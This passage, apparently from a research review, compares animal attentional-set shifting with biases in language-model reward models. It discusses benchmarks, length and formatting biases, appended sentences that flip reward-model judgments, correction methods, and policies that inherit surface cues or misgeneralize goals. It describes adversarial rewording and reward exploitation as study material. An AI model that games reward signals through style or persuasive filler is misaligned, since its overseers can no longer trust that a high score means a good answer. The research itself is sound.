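The researchers could copy each trained model and give one copy the ID problem and the other the ED problem, so the two learners would be identical until the shift. In half of the experiment, the non-decisive dimension would not predict the winner during training, as in the rat task. In the other half, it would favour the same response as the decisive dimension in 90% of comparisons, which is closer to real preference data and would test the effect of blocking. In the final problem, the non-decisive dimension would favour the winner half the time in every group.

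The outcome is the number of labels a model needs to reach 90% accuracy on unseen comparisons, half of them conflict trials. The researchers would add 20 labels at a time. After each addition, they would retrain from the copy made before the shift until the loss stopped falling, so that the outcome measures labels and not training steps. Models that never reached 90% would stay in the analysis, with the maximum number of labels as their score. The researchers would repeat the procedure with different random starting points, problems and winning exemplars, and treat each repetition as one learner.

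Prediction 2 is that models trained on layout need more labels to learn the final mistake problem than models trained on mistakes do. An increase close to zero would refute it for the models tested, for example if the 95% confidence interval excluded an increase of 10% or more. Control rats needed about 40% more trials, so a 10% threshold allows the effect to be much smaller in models than in rats. The null result would count only if each ID group had learned its final problem faster than untrained models given the same problem. Otherwise the models may never have formed a set.

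The untrained models would also help explain a positive result. If models trained on layout learned the mistake problem as quickly as untrained models, the shift cost would come entirely from the advantage that earlier practice gave the ID group. If the layout-trained models learned it more slowly, their earlier training made the new dimension harder to learn, and developers would have a reason to start again from the original language model instead of correcting the biased one.

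## Fixed preference models when form and substance disagree

Prediction 1 concerns a preference model whose training is finished. Testing the prediction requires conflict trials, in which the better answer has the less attractive form. The model's weights don't change during the test, so the results resemble a rat's first choices after an ED shift, before feedback has had any effect. They show how much the model relies on form, but not how quickly it could learn to rely on something else.

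### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. It contains 1,327 questions and requests in four areas: chat, math, code and safety. Each has a correct and a wrong answer, in most cases both from GPT-4o, so a preference model can't succeed by recognizing which answer came from the stronger model. For math and code, the researchers sampled several answers and kept one right and one wrong. For chat, they had GPT-4o add factual errors to a correct answer, and people checked the results.

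Every answer has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons.

| | Wrong answer is concise | Wrong answer is detailed | Wrong answer is detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
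| Correct answer is detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct answer is detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The hard pairs are the conflict trials. On the easy pairs, a model can choose correctly every time just by favoring the more elaborate answer. The normal pairs are not perfectly matched, because in chat the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones.

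The table shows the percentage of pairs on which a model scored the correct answer higher. The first four rows come from the original test of nearly 40 models. The last three are from the newer Skywork V2 series, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *Open Rubric System* (2026) reproduce their scores.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |
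| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |

The original Skywork model had the highest average in 2024, yet it scored below chance on the hard pairs. As with Medin's monkeys, comparing easy and hard pairs shows how often the old dimension decided the choice. Every easy pair has a hard counterpart in which the two answers swap forms, so a model that gets the easy pair right and the hard pair wrong has chosen the more elaborate answer both times. The share of such cases is at least the easy score minus the hard score, and at most the share of hard pairs the model got wrong. The original Skywork model therefore chose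 by form, in favor of the elaborate answer, in between 42% and 53% of these matched cases. For the newer Llama-based model, the range is 10.5% to 13.5%.

SOLAR scored higher on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, so it tended to favor the plainer answer. Its 69.4% on the hard pairs was the highest of the 20 models with the best averages, but that score reflects a different bias more than good judgment, since SOLAR scored only 67.6% on the normal pairs.

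The 2024 leader's results on the hard pairs also varied widely by domain. It scored 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, which implies an average of about 64% in chat and safety. The difference in length can't explain why math was so difficult, because a Markdown answer is a little over twice as long as a concise one in math but more than ten times as long in chat. The errors in math were probably harder to detect, so even a modest difference in form could decide the choice.

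Newer models have improved most on pairs where form misleads. Among the Qwen3-based Skywork V2 models, the hard score rises from 54.8% for the smallest model to 70.1% for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the easy score hardly changes. The underlying language model matters about as much, since the Llama-based model of the same size scores 16 points higher on the hard pairs than the Qwen3-based one.

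Its average of 92.8% is still the highest in the 2026 comparisons. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% for a system that has a language model follow an evaluation procedure. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an average of 76.1% as the best among open-source models, but its table leaves out the Skywork V2 series.

A good score on RM-Bench doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five preference models on RM-Bench's hard pairs and on real chatbot answers where style conflicted with people's votes. The models averaged 52.5% on the hard pairs and 32.8% on the chatbot answers. A small Skywork V2 model scored 60.0% and 22.9%. However, the votes are a less reliable standard than a checked math answer, and choosing cases where people voted against the more attractive style tends to pick out careless votes, which would make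 the models look worse than they are.

### Biases that remain in strong models

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five preference models for several other biases. Four of the models were recent and strong, and the fifth was an older model, DeBERTa.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length with grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a wordier correct answer of about 477. A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. DeBERTa did much better when the correct answer was long. Several of the newer models did worse, so they sometimes rejected a correct answer because it was wordy. Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the preference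 for long answers from the training data had created the opposite preference. That would be an example of the reversal in prediction 3, although the experiment didn't follow the models through training.

All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, the models usually preferred the one that sounded certain, which is the opposite of what a user would need. Every model also favored some positions in a list of options over others.

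The researchers also tested whether preference models favor the writing styles of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to each answer. They counted an answer as typical of one model if that model assigned it a higher probability than the others did. They then checked whether the preference models gave typical answers higher scores.

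The correlations were weak, with an average size of about 0.1, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They also went in both directions, so the preference models rewarded some styles and penalized others. It would therefore be too strong to say that the models favor familiar styles. The test also doesn't control for quality, so a preference model could be rewarding answers typical of a good language model because those answers are better.

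### Surface rules in the test data

A preference model can also do well on a test because the surface dimension happens to predict the right answer. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose simple rules about an answer's form and write each as a short piece of code. They ran every rule on RewardBench 2, a common test of preference models, and kept those that predicted the preferred or rejected answers in two separate parts of the data. The table gives one example from each of four subsets. An odds ratio of 2.8 means that the odds of being preferred are 2.8 times as high for answers that fit the rule as for answers that don't.

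| Subset | Surface rule | Answers that fit the rule tend to be | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Safety | Apologetic words, such as "sorry" | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |

For rejected answers, the ratio refers to the odds of being rejected. None of 95 candidate rules passed in the subset on following precise instructions.

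A model that scored long answers lower would have an advantage on the Focus subset, regardless of how well it judged their content. But a rule based on form can also track substance. An apology, for example, often introduces a refusal, and refusing may be the correct response to a dangerous request.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any preference model used these rules, and another of their experiments shows that a model may not use every rule that predicts the answers in its training data. They trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found ten surface rules that predicted the answers in the training data. They then edited the sentences to remove each pattern without changing the right answer. This reliably affected BERT's predictions for nine of the rules and RoBERTa's for six. For one rule, removing the pattern had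 no reliable effect on either model, even though the rule had an odds ratio of about 10. Different learners can therefore form different attentional sets from the same data.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach, starting with pairs that a preference model judges correctly and searching for changes in wording that reverse the choice. One method adds a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse answer and a warning to the better one. The other method uses GPT-4o to paraphrase the words that most affect the score, for up to 15 rounds.

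The table shows the share of initially correct choices that each method reversed in two Skywork V2 models.

| Model | Pairs | Added sentences | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 36% | 41% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | Truthfulness | 85% | 63% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 33% | 38% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Truthfulness | 72% | 64% |

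The researchers searched for changes that would work and counted any success, so these are not error rates for ordinary use. The truthfulness figures also cover only the 28% of pairs on which both models chose correctly before any change. Adding a warning that an answer may be harmful is not a purely superficial change, and some readers would also trust the answer less. The paraphrases are better evidence of reliance on form, if they preserve the meaning.

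The study also examined the models' internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-describes another network's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For the Llama-based model, a classifier using these features distinguished paraphrased harmlessness pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy. With the raw activity, its accuracy was only 50.9%, about chance. The reversals therefore leave a recognizable trace inside the model, but a trace of the new wording doesn't show that the model still represented which answer was better.

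### Unable to detect substance, or weighting it too little

A model can fail on a conflict trial for two reasons. It may not distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one, so its preference depends on form, or it may detect the difference in correctness but give form more weight. A low score on hard pairs doesn't show which reason applies, just as errors after an ED shift don't show whether the cause is perseveration or learned irrelevance.

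Comparing answers with the same form shows how much a preference model responds to substance. *RM-Bench* reports one model's scores for three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, received 4.48, and a wrong one that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" received 4.47. Adding a clause to the wrong explanation raised its score to 4.66. The error changed the score by 0.01 and the extra clause changed it by 0.19, so this model barely detected the error.

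Across the whole test, the 2024 leader got 74.7% of the normal pairs right, so it could often detect substance when form didn't interfere. It got 46.6% of the hard pairs right, so form often outweighed the substance it had detected. Nemotron, which scores correctness and verbosity separately, seems to have had trouble detecting substance itself in math and code. Its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in those domains and separated clearly only in safety.

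Fein and colleagues' test is the most direct because it uses the same questions with and without the misleading cue. They selected questions on which a preference model scored the correct answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to each question. The table shows how often the model then favored the suggested answer.

| Model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
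|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The AllenAI model clearly gives substance too little weight. It could identify these answers without help, but a wrong suggestion changed its choice more than half the time. DeBERTa, by contrast, followed wrong suggestions about as often as correct ones, so many of its original successes may have been correct by chance. For such a model, reducing the influence of the user's opinion wouldn't be enough.

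Changing only a model's last layer, as researchers have done with image classifiers, can also separate the causes. If accuracy then rises well above chance, the model must already have represented something about substance. Liu, Miao and colleagues edited the last layers of their five models to reduce the influence of features such as length and confidence. The average score on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, so the models already contained some useful information but underweighted it. On the pairs based on people's votes, the average rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is chance level. A model could reach that score by losing its preference for style without detecting anything about quality.

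### Does prediction 1 hold?

Prediction 1 must hold for a model that gives each answer a score, as long as its weights are fixed. The tests also show that the failure rate varies widely, with error rates on hard pairs ranging from 13.5% to 65% among the models in the table of RM-Bench scores.

A model gets a high hard score because training left it less reliant on length and formatting, or better at detecting errors, not because it shifted during the test. It may still rely on another surface dimension, such as confidence or agreement with the user. For example, the Skywork V2 model that does best on RM-Bench follows a wrong suggestion in 31% of the cases where it would otherwise be right.

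The prediction also needs to be qualified for preference models that write out a judgment before choosing. Chen and colleagues train theirs to list the differences between two answers and label each as material or immaterial. Such a model still has fixed weights, but its choice can depend on instructions in its input. Developers might therefore be able to tell it that a different dimension now matters, which they can't do with a model that reads only the question and the answer.

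### How a policy inherits the surface dimension

Errors in a preference model matter most when developers use its scores to select answers or to train another language model, called the *policy*. Suppose the preference model gives quality a weight of 1.34 and length a weight of 1.95, as in the earlier example of a model that learned about length first, and that a policy's answers vary equally and independently in quality and length. If developers sample 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, that answer will on average be 1.0 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 1.46 above it in length. Selecting by quality alone would raise quality by an average of 1.77 standard deviations and leave average length unchanged.

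Training a policy by reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If longer answers score higher, the policy's answers will tend to get longer with each round. Developers usually penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point, which slows the drift, but the preference model still scores longer answers higher. The policy can therefore keep giving longer answers even after the preference model is removed.

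Liu, Miao and colleagues observed this with RM-Mistral-7B, the model with the lowest hard score in the table above. Training a small Qwen3 policy against it increased the policy's average answer from 274 to 331 words, while another AI system's quality rating rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. Training against the version with the edited last layer gave an average of 285 words and a rating of 4.53. Only the preference model differed between the two runs, so the original model's scores probably caused the extra length. A Llama policy showed a smaller increase, from 301 to 318 words, and its quality improved about equally with either version.

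The link between a preference model's test score and the behavior of the resulting policy is less well established. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that preference models with higher hard scores in chat produced policies that depended less on style. They also found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the policies' performance on other tasks (p = 0.07). Both results come from only four preference models. Together, the correlation and p-value imply about 12 data points, which can't be independent if they all come from the same four models.

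A policy can also learn to follow the wrong cue when its rewards are correct. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the end. They had no chance to learn during the test that the end of the level no longer marked the goal. Placing the coin elsewhere in even a small percentage of the training levels made the mistake much less common, as one would expect if learning depends on conflict trials.

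Later work has tried to produce those trials automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents in simple grid worlds were more likely to pursue the intended goal when they were trained on the levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible result. This worked better than choosing levels at random, though not in every case.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues returned to CoinRun and let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which improved its performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. Their analysis suggests that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. If so, correcting the agent would require teaching it to recognize the coin as well as to pursue it,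 because it had no representation of the coin to give more weight to.

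## Preference models that are retrained or corrected

Developers can correct a preference model by retraining it, adjusting its scores or editing its internal activity. Retraining is the closest equivalent to the trials after an ED shift, because new feedback can change what the model relies on. Weakening the model's reliance on an old surface dimension doesn't necessarily strengthen its reliance on substance. The model may prefer the opposite form or start relying on another surface dimension, as prediction 3 says, and its accuracy on conflict trials can rise in either case.

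### Reweighting the training data

*Patterning in Practice* corrects a model by changing how much each training comparison counts. The researchers used a version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and about 75,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a preference model on the comparisons as they are.
2. Produce 400 slightly different versions of it by continuing the training with random noise, while keeping the weights close to where they were.
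3. For each training comparison, check whether the versions that do better on it also do better on the easy, normal and hard pairs of RM-Bench. This covariance estimates how each score would change if the comparison counted for more.
4. Calculate weights that should make the model worse on easy pairs and better on normal and hard ones, then train a new model from the original Gemma with those weights.

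The desired change includes making the model worse on easy pairs, because form helps it there and a model that stops rewarding form must lose that help. Many sets of weights on the comparisons could produce this change, and the method picks the set closest to equal weights. About 5% of the comparisons get a negative weight. For these, the researchers swapped the winner and the loser and used the weight's absolute value.

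The weights tended to be lower when the winning answer was longer (a correlation of −0.23 with the difference in word count). To test whether length alone would be enough, the researchers trained another model using weights that depended only on that difference. The table shows accuracy from one run of each model.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 87.6 | 70.0 | 42.0 | 45.6 |
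| Patterned | 74.0 | 68.7 | 54.3 | 19.7 |
| Length only | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | −25.7 |

Over five runs, patterning raised hard accuracy on RM-Bench by an average of 14.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by 14.0 and normal accuracy by 1.5. It lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 1.4 points, while the length-only model lost 9.4 in its single run. Neither test is fully independent, because the researchers used RM-Bench to determine the weights and consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

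The weights also improved other Gemma models. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and by 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 in a Llama model. The comparisons that matter for one learner may therefore matter much less for another trained on the same data.

### A reversal on length

The length-only model reversed its preference on length and showed no sign of moving to substance. It did best of the three models on hard pairs, but it did much better on those than on easy pairs, whereas a model that ignored form would do about equally well on both. Matching each easy pair with its hard counterpart, as before, shows that the model chose the plainer answer both times in at least 25.7% of cases. It also did slightly worse than the control on normal pairs, where form gives little help.

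The weights themselves explain why. From the figures in *Patterning in Practice*, the length-only weight works out at about

0.97 − 2.47*z*

where *z* is the winner's advantage in words, measured in standard deviations from the average. The formula applies when *z* is between −1 and 1, and all other comparisons keep a weight of 1. A comparison with *z* = −1 counts 3.4 times. At *z* = 1 the weight is −1.5, so if the researchers treated negative weights as they did in the main method, the shorter answer became the winner and the comparison counted one and a half times. Many of the new labels would then reward short answers directly. The researchers didn't tune the strength of this correction, and a weaker one might have stopped closer to neutral.

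The patterned model's average also hides a partial reversal. The table shows its accuracy before and after the correction, averaged over five runs.

| Type of request | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Harmful | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
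| Harmless but alarming | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |

In chat, the overall preference for elaborate answers disappeared. The model still did better when both answers had the same form, so differences in form probably still disturbed its judgments, but no longer in a consistent direction. In code, nothing changed. The model was barely above chance even on normal code pairs, so it had little ability to judge answers by their substance instead.

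The last row covers requests such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is to help. On these requests, the model became biased toward the plainer answer. The researchers traced much of this bias to 2,112 training comparisons in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These comparisons had an average weight of 0.27, and 27% of them had their labels swapped. When the researchers set all of these weights back to 1 and retrained, the loss on the easy pairs in this row shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on hard pairs remained. Length isn't purely superficial in these comparisons, since a helpful answer to a harmless question is usually longer than a refusal.

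### Editing a model without retraining it

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) correct a preference model without new feedback. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown and then remove the formatting from each. They ran both versions through the preference model and used sparse autoencoders to break down its internal activity into features. They looked for features that were more active for the Markdown version, and by a similar amount across pairs. When the model scores new answers, the method sets the ten features that best fit these criteria to zero and reconstructs the activity without them. Most of the top-ranked features were in the network's early layers, and some responded to specific symbols, such as the double asterisks that mark bold text.

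Across six Llama-based models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 46.2% to 53.5%. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs and by 1.0 point on normal pairs. The gap between easy and hard pairs narrowed by only about 30%, perhaps because RM-Bench varies length as well as Markdown.

Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain answers from the model's activity. On the original Skywork model, this raised hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, but easy accuracy fell to 20.8% and normal accuracy to 54.0%. The edited model mostly chose the plainer answer and had lost nearly all its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

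The next table shows how much each correction changed accuracy on RM-Bench, in percentage points. The starting models differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterning | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Patterning, with targets for each type of request | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| Reweighting by length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 |
| SteerRM, average of six models | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
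| SteerRM on Tulu, with features found in Skywork | −37.7 | −10.4 | +28.4 |
| Subtracting the average difference, Skywork | −68.1 | −20.9 | +34.2 |

The three largest gains on hard pairs came with the three largest losses on normal pairs. No correction raised normal accuracy by more than 0.6 points, so the gains came from weakening or reversing the effect of form, not from detecting errors better. A hard score well above the normal score is a warning sign, because the model must then be favoring answers for being plain. The model in the second row has the best balance on RM-Bench, but it lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

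SteerRM may also work for dimensions other than formatting. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers reduced the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The test used 200 pairs, however, so the recovery amounts to ten more pairs judged correctly.

### When another surface dimension takes over

A correction may also make a model rely on another surface dimension, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. This can happen when surface dimensions are correlated and each carries some information about quality. Lamparth and colleagues argue that developers usually miss it because they test a correction on a fixed set of answers, while a policy trained against the corrected scores produces different ones.

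A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a preference model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations. A policy learns to produce high-scoring answers but pays a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. If the three features are normally distributed, removing length from the score changes the policy's average answer as follows:

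- change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence)/β
- change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality)/β

The correlations are those among the policy's answers before training. If β is 1 and the correlations are −0.3 and 0.2, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations and quality falls by 0.2. With a different starting policy, the same correction could improve quality and leave confidence unchanged. A fixed test set can't distinguish these cases, because the scores of its answers don't depend on the policy. Lamparth and colleagues use such an example to prove that no measurement on a fixed test set alone can always separate a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known.

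They define substitution more broadly than the name suggests, as any correction that changes another surface feature without improving quality. A fall in confidence would therefore count as well as a rise.

In their main experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy against a Skywork V2 preference model, with a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

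| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the changes. Whether the policy had moved from length to confidence as a way of earning reward is less clear. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, and shorter answers may leave less room to work out or qualify a claim. Training a policy with the length penalty and no preference model would help separate these explanations.

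A correlation between two surface dimensions also doesn't guarantee that a policy will substitute one for the other. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. In the training experiment, the policy's tendency to give in to users showed no reliable change, even though this correlation suggests that a length penalty might make a policy more agreeable.

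Lamparth and colleagues found clearer evidence of reversal when they tested a correction by Huang and colleagues, which estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. Across five preference models, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of questions. That figure pools answers to different questions, some of which need longer answers than others. A preference model has to choose between answers to the same question, and among those, all four recent models now favored shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation with length than before. On grade-school math problems, all five models ended up favoring longer answers. A correction can therefore look neutral on average and still push choices in opposite directions on different kinds of questions.

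The evidence for prediction 3 is therefore uneven. Reversal has occurred after reweighting, score adjustment and internal editing. The best evidence for a move to another surface dimension comes from one experiment on a policy, in which the preference model's weights never changed. Other cases may have gone unnoticed. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none in which researchers had tracked enough other features in a trained policy to rule out substitution.

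### Training on ties

Ties, in which two equally good answers differ in form and the winner is random, avoid the cause of the length-only reversal. If the answers differ by one unit of length and the model's length weight is *w*, gradient descent moves the weight down, on average, in proportion to

σ(*w*) − 1/2

At the length weight of 2.2 from the two-feature example, a tie's downward push on the weight is 0.40. The push falls to zero when the weight reaches zero, and at a weight of −0.4 it is −0.10, so the tie moves the weight back up. New comparisons in which the shorter answer always wins keep pushing the weight down even after it passes zero.

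The formula also shows that a tie has little effect if the model already scores its two answers equally. In selective tie learning, Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties whose answers a biased model scores most unequally. They tested this on the hotel task and on a task in which the safe answer to a request should win and usually also contains more copies of an emoji. The learners were small language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model. An answer's score depended on how much more likely it was under the trained model than under the original.

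When the surface cues pointed to the wrong hotel, models chose the right one 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ties. The biased model did so 30.5% of the time. In the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ties. The next table shows other results with all 2,000 ties. Sensitivity is the average squared difference in score between equally good answers that differ in the surface cue.

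| Task and model | Accuracy, cue uninformative | Accuracy, cue helpful | Sensitivity to cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, biased model | 73.4% | 97.8% | 27.4 |
| Hotels, trained afresh with ties | 95.8% | 97.9% | 0.5 |
| Hotels, biased model trained further with ties | 86.9% | 98.6% | 32.8 |
| Emojis, biased model | 71.1% | 96.1% | 20.7 |
| Emojis, trained afresh with ties | 84.0% | 92.6% | 0.7 |
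| Emojis, biased model trained further with ties | 81.7% | 96.4% | 24.7 |

The models trained afresh improved even when the cue was uninformative, which would not happen if they had merely reversed their preference for the cue, so they did move toward substance. Ordinary accuracy fell by 3.5 points in the emoji task and did not fall in the hotel task. These conditions were favorable because the researchers knew exactly which cue to neutralize and could construct perfect ties.

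The biased models that received further training also became more accurate, yet their scores remained at least as sensitive to the old cue. This sensitivity may reflect larger scores rather than perseveration. Doubling every score would quadruple the sensitivity measure without changing any choice, and these models had seen the original comparisons twice, which tends to spread scores apart. Their better accuracy suggests that they relied less on the cue relative to quality.

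These experiments also bear on prediction 4, that change is slower when conflict trials are rarer. Ties made up 2% of the training pairs when 100 ties were included and 29% when 2,000 were. As their share rose, models trained afresh with selected ties became much more accurate against misleading cues in both tasks, going from 50.3% to 75.5% in the emoji task. This is in the predicted direction, though ties are not quite conflict trials, because they show that a cue is useless without showing what to use instead. The number of ties rose with their share, so the experiment can't be used to tell which of the two mattered.

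Ordinary preference models more likely come to rely on length initially because quality is hard to judge than because they rarely see shorter answers win. According to figures cited in *Patterning in Practice*, the longer answer wins only 56% to 63% of the comparisons in open preference datasets, so wins for shorter answers are common. Models still turn this mild imbalance into a strong preference for length.

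### The missing ID comparison

Prediction 2, that a neglected dimension takes more labels to learn, remains untested because none of these studies includes an ID problem. They can show whether a model shifted, partly shifted or reversed, but not whether shifting took more labels than learning a new problem on the same dimension. If a biased model needs 500 ties to recover, nobody knows whether it would have needed 50 or 500 new labels to learn another problem based on surface cues.

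Several of the studies couldn't have measured the added difficulty of shifting dimensions, even with an ID group. Patterning trains a new model from the original Gemma, so the corrected model has no earlier attentional set to abandon. SteerRM involves no learning after the edit. The length penalty changes what a policy learns but leaves the preference model unchanged.

The comparison between fresh and further training comes closest. The emoji task repeated the hotel task's pattern. When the cue misled, the biased models were ahead of the fresh ones with 100 ties (61.3% against 50.3%) and behind with 2,000 (66.8% against 75.5%). But when Moya and colleagues ran the comparison on simpler learners, training history had almost no effect. A model with one weight per feature reached the same solution from either starting point, because its loss has a single minimum. In a small neural network trained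 until its loss had largely settled, the two histories differed by less than half a percentage point. The language models made only one pass through the corrective data, so their difference may reflect how briefly they trained. If so, developers would need extra training steps but no extra labels to overcome an earlier set, and prediction 2 would be wrong.

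## Language models that receive feedback during a session

Developers correct a preference model between uses, but a language model can change its behavior during a session. Its weights stay the same, while its *context*, the text it responds to, grows with each answer and piece of feedback. Prediction 5 is that such a model can shift without retraining but may perseverate. Researchers have tested this mostly with versions of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and, more recently, with agents whose tools stop working.

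### Three card-sorting studies

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes an early test, by Kennedy and Nowak in 2024, in which ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo learned to match cards by colour. After the rule changed to shape, its accuracy was only 25.1%. Guessing among four cards would give 25%, but so would continuing to match by colour, because colour and shape lead to the same card a quarter of the time in a full deck. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model kept matching by colour or lost track of the task.

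Three studies of newer models reached different conclusions. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reported that the models performed at a human level. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found accuracy far below people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most models beat people but made mostly perseverative errors.

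Whether the models reasoned before answering explains much of the disagreement. Hao and colleagues showed three models the cards as either images or written descriptions, and asked them either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. The rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. The table gives the average number of rules each model completed in 64 trials, over ten sessions per condition. Thirty healthy adults completed an average of 4.7 rules.

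| Model | Image, answer only | Text, answer only | Image, with reasoning | Text, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

Without reasoning, most sessions ended before the model had completed one rule. Claude identified every colour, shape and number correctly in a separate check but still completed almost no rules from images when it had to answer at once, so misreading the cards isn't the main reason. Misreading may explain some of the gap between images and text for GPT-4o, which nearly always counted six cards when there were five.

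The models' scores also depended on the wording of the instructions, which included a sentence ruling out combinations of colour, shape and number. When Hao and colleagues removed that sentence, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 rules to 2.6, while Claude's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. The researchers also replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results hardly changed, so the models weren't just repeating memorized examples with the usual cards, though they could still have recognized the test's structure, which stayed the same.

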